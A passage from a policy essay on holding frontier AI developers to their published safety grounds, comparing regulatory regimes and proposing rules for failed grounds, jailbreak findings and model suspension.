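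| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | Their own published frameworks | The attorney general | By publishing the change and a justification | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Nobody, as far as the grounds go | Nothing fixed | METR, with access that Anthropic grants | In the next report | Mostly criticism |
| EU model report | Developers that sign the code | Updating the report when its justification fails | The AI Office | By a dated version with a changelog | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the failing also breaks the AI Act |
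| Offshore safety case | Operators | The procedures in the accepted case | HSE and an independent verifier | Material changes need acceptance | A fine or up to two years in prison |
| Reactor licence | Licence holders | Technical specifications | The NRC | By licence amendment | Repair or shutdown, and possible penalties |
| Registered trial | Researchers | The outcomes they named | Journals in principle, volunteers in practice | By declaring the change | Usually nothing |

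Of the practices in the table, only the bill of particulars and the rule for agencies generally restrict what someone may argue later. The offshore and nuclear rules govern what companies do, so any success those industries have had is poor evidence for confinement, though it is better evidence for short lists, regular tests and prompt repair.

How well a practice works seems to depend more on who checks the commitment than on how it is worded. Wadford could object as soon as the prosecutor went beyond the bill of particulars. But HSE acted on BP's broken firewater pump only after a fire, and leading medical journals often printed outcomes that did not match the registered ones.

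Larkfield's statement takes its monthly test and the possibility of prompt repair from reactor licences, and its end conditions and dated changes resemble those in the EU's code. If an outside body also had to accept a new ground before Larkfield could use it, as the British authorities must for offshore installations, the company could not simply replace a failed argument with a worse one.

### Four objections

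Developers bound by their statements might make only trivial claims. Larkfield, for example, could set the pass mark at 20 per cent, which its safeguard would always meet. One remedy is to let someone refuse the statement, and the reasoning entry makes that easier. If the safeguard blocks only one request in five, an attacker gets 20 through, on average, before the fifth block, so the mark is too low by Larkfield's own argument. This works less well for alignment. A reviewer can't similarly calculate how much evidence of good behaviour would show that a model has no dangerous goals, and Westover's complaint that auditors have no settled principles fully applies there.

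Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can make a strong claim, such as "no cyber risk", in which people will have little confidence, or a weaker one that puts an upper limit on the probability of harm above a stated size. The weaker claim may give a regulator more useful information.

The probability figures explain why a developer would be tempted to list every ground it can think of. The best way to discourage this is probably to count a ground only if the developer gives it a test, a pass mark and an end condition, and to make the developer announce any ground that fails. If Larkfield listed ten grounds, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing within six months, it would have about a 65 per cent chance of having to announce at least one failure. A fixed limit on the number of grounds would be simpler, but it would not suit an argument like Anthropic's on sabotage, which needed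 a few dozen small claims.

It is harder to stop developers from disclosing less. Vagueness already protects companies, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed, and confinement would give them another reason to stay silent. Larkfield might also avoid running a test if it thought the result could end its claim.

A voluntary scheme has no good answer to this objection, because a developer can refuse to join. A compulsory one could specify the entries developers must fill in and have outsiders choose and run the tests. It could also bind developers only to the statement, not to the rest of the system card, so that staff could mention doubts and unfinished work there without creating new commitments. Regulators could keep sensitive details confidential. There may also be less disclosure to lose than the objection assumes. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit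 and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found that businesses building products on frontier models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but developers do not currently supply one.

Finally, a company may put its effort into defending the wording instead of making the model safe. Its engineers might tune the safeguard to the fourth edition of the laboratory's test until it scores 99 per cent but still misses newer kinds of attack. The laboratory can reduce this problem by keeping the test requests secret and replacing them often. It would need to run the old and new editions side by side for a month to tell whether a lower score meant a worse safeguard or a harder test.

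Lawyers could also end up writing a statement that nobody in charge understands. Barrett and colleagues think ordinary safety cases already face this danger, because developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write their documents. They suggest that whoever approves a system should also write a personal statement of what they do and do not understand about it, and show that they can explain the safety argument, revise it, and predict what would happen if something changed. Larkfield's chief executive might have to predict, before seeing the June results, how a jailbreak would change the 95 per cent figure. The proposal is sensible but largely untested, since Barrett and colleagues worked through two scenarios themselves and have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers.

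### Whether confinement should bind only the developer

Larkfield's statement should confine only the company. Courts confine prosecutors to the particulars they have given, but confining outside testers to Larkfield's statement would shut out new evidence of danger, and testers have no say in its contents.

Developers could fairly object that this lets them keep facing new accusations while holding them to their original defences. As a partial remedy, a tester who raises a new danger should have to give Larkfield the evidence and some time to answer, unless the danger is urgent. Larkfield should also be able to amend its statement in reply. A new accusation about a risk that the statement never covered should not count as a breach of the statement.

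A more awkward problem is that the same evidence can both help and hurt the developer's case. In June, a single set of experiments might show both that the jailbreak works and that Heron 2 then fails to complete an attack. If the regulator heard the first result and refused to hear the second, it would overestimate the risk. That mistake would hurt customers, some of whom may be using the model to find and fix security holes in their own networks.

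The regulator should consider all the evidence, from either side, when it decides whether people can safely keep using the model. It should confine Larkfield to its stated grounds only when it decides whether the company met its obligations before the release and whether to penalise it. This confinement is narrower than the one Wadford won in North Carolina, but it would still prevent Larkfield from using a lucky discovery in June to excuse careless work in March.

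### Whether a failed ground should stop deployment

Regulators could require a developer to withdraw a model as soon as a stated ground fails, or only to file a new statement. The right choice depends on how likely it is that the model has become dangerous and on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that it is dangerous, *H* the expected daily harm if it is, and *C* the daily cost of suspending a model that is actually safe. Suspending is better when

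*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as a needless suspension, the threshold for suspending is about a 1 per cent chance that Heron 2 has become seriously dangerous. After the score of 94.8 per cent in May, the chance is almost certainly lower, and a retest is enough. After the jailbreak in June, before anyone has tested the model's ability, the chance could easily be higher, so Larkfield should suspend something.

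A suspension need not cover the whole service. Larkfield could switch off help with security work for customers it has not vetted and leave the rest running. If this costs a tenth as much as a full suspension and prevents the same harm, it is worth doing even when the chance of danger is only about 0.1 per cent. A limited restriction lets a regulator act on weaker evidence, in cases where it would hesitate to take a popular product away from millions of people.

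Requiring only a new statement would be too lenient, because without a deadline the developer would have as little reason to hurry as the Environmental Protection Agency had with its air-pollution regulations. Automatically banning the whole model would be too harsh, and would give developers a strong reason not to look for failures.

A workable rule would resemble the time limits in reactor licences. If a main ground failed, Larkfield would have to restrict the affected use within a day. It would then have two weeks to file a new ground and get an outside reviewer to accept it, or it would have to suspend the model. It would get the two weeks only if it had reported the failure promptly, which would discourage it from hiding failures. If another filed ground still held and was enough by itself, the model could stay on sale, but the reviewer would first have to check that the same problem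 had not defeated that ground too.
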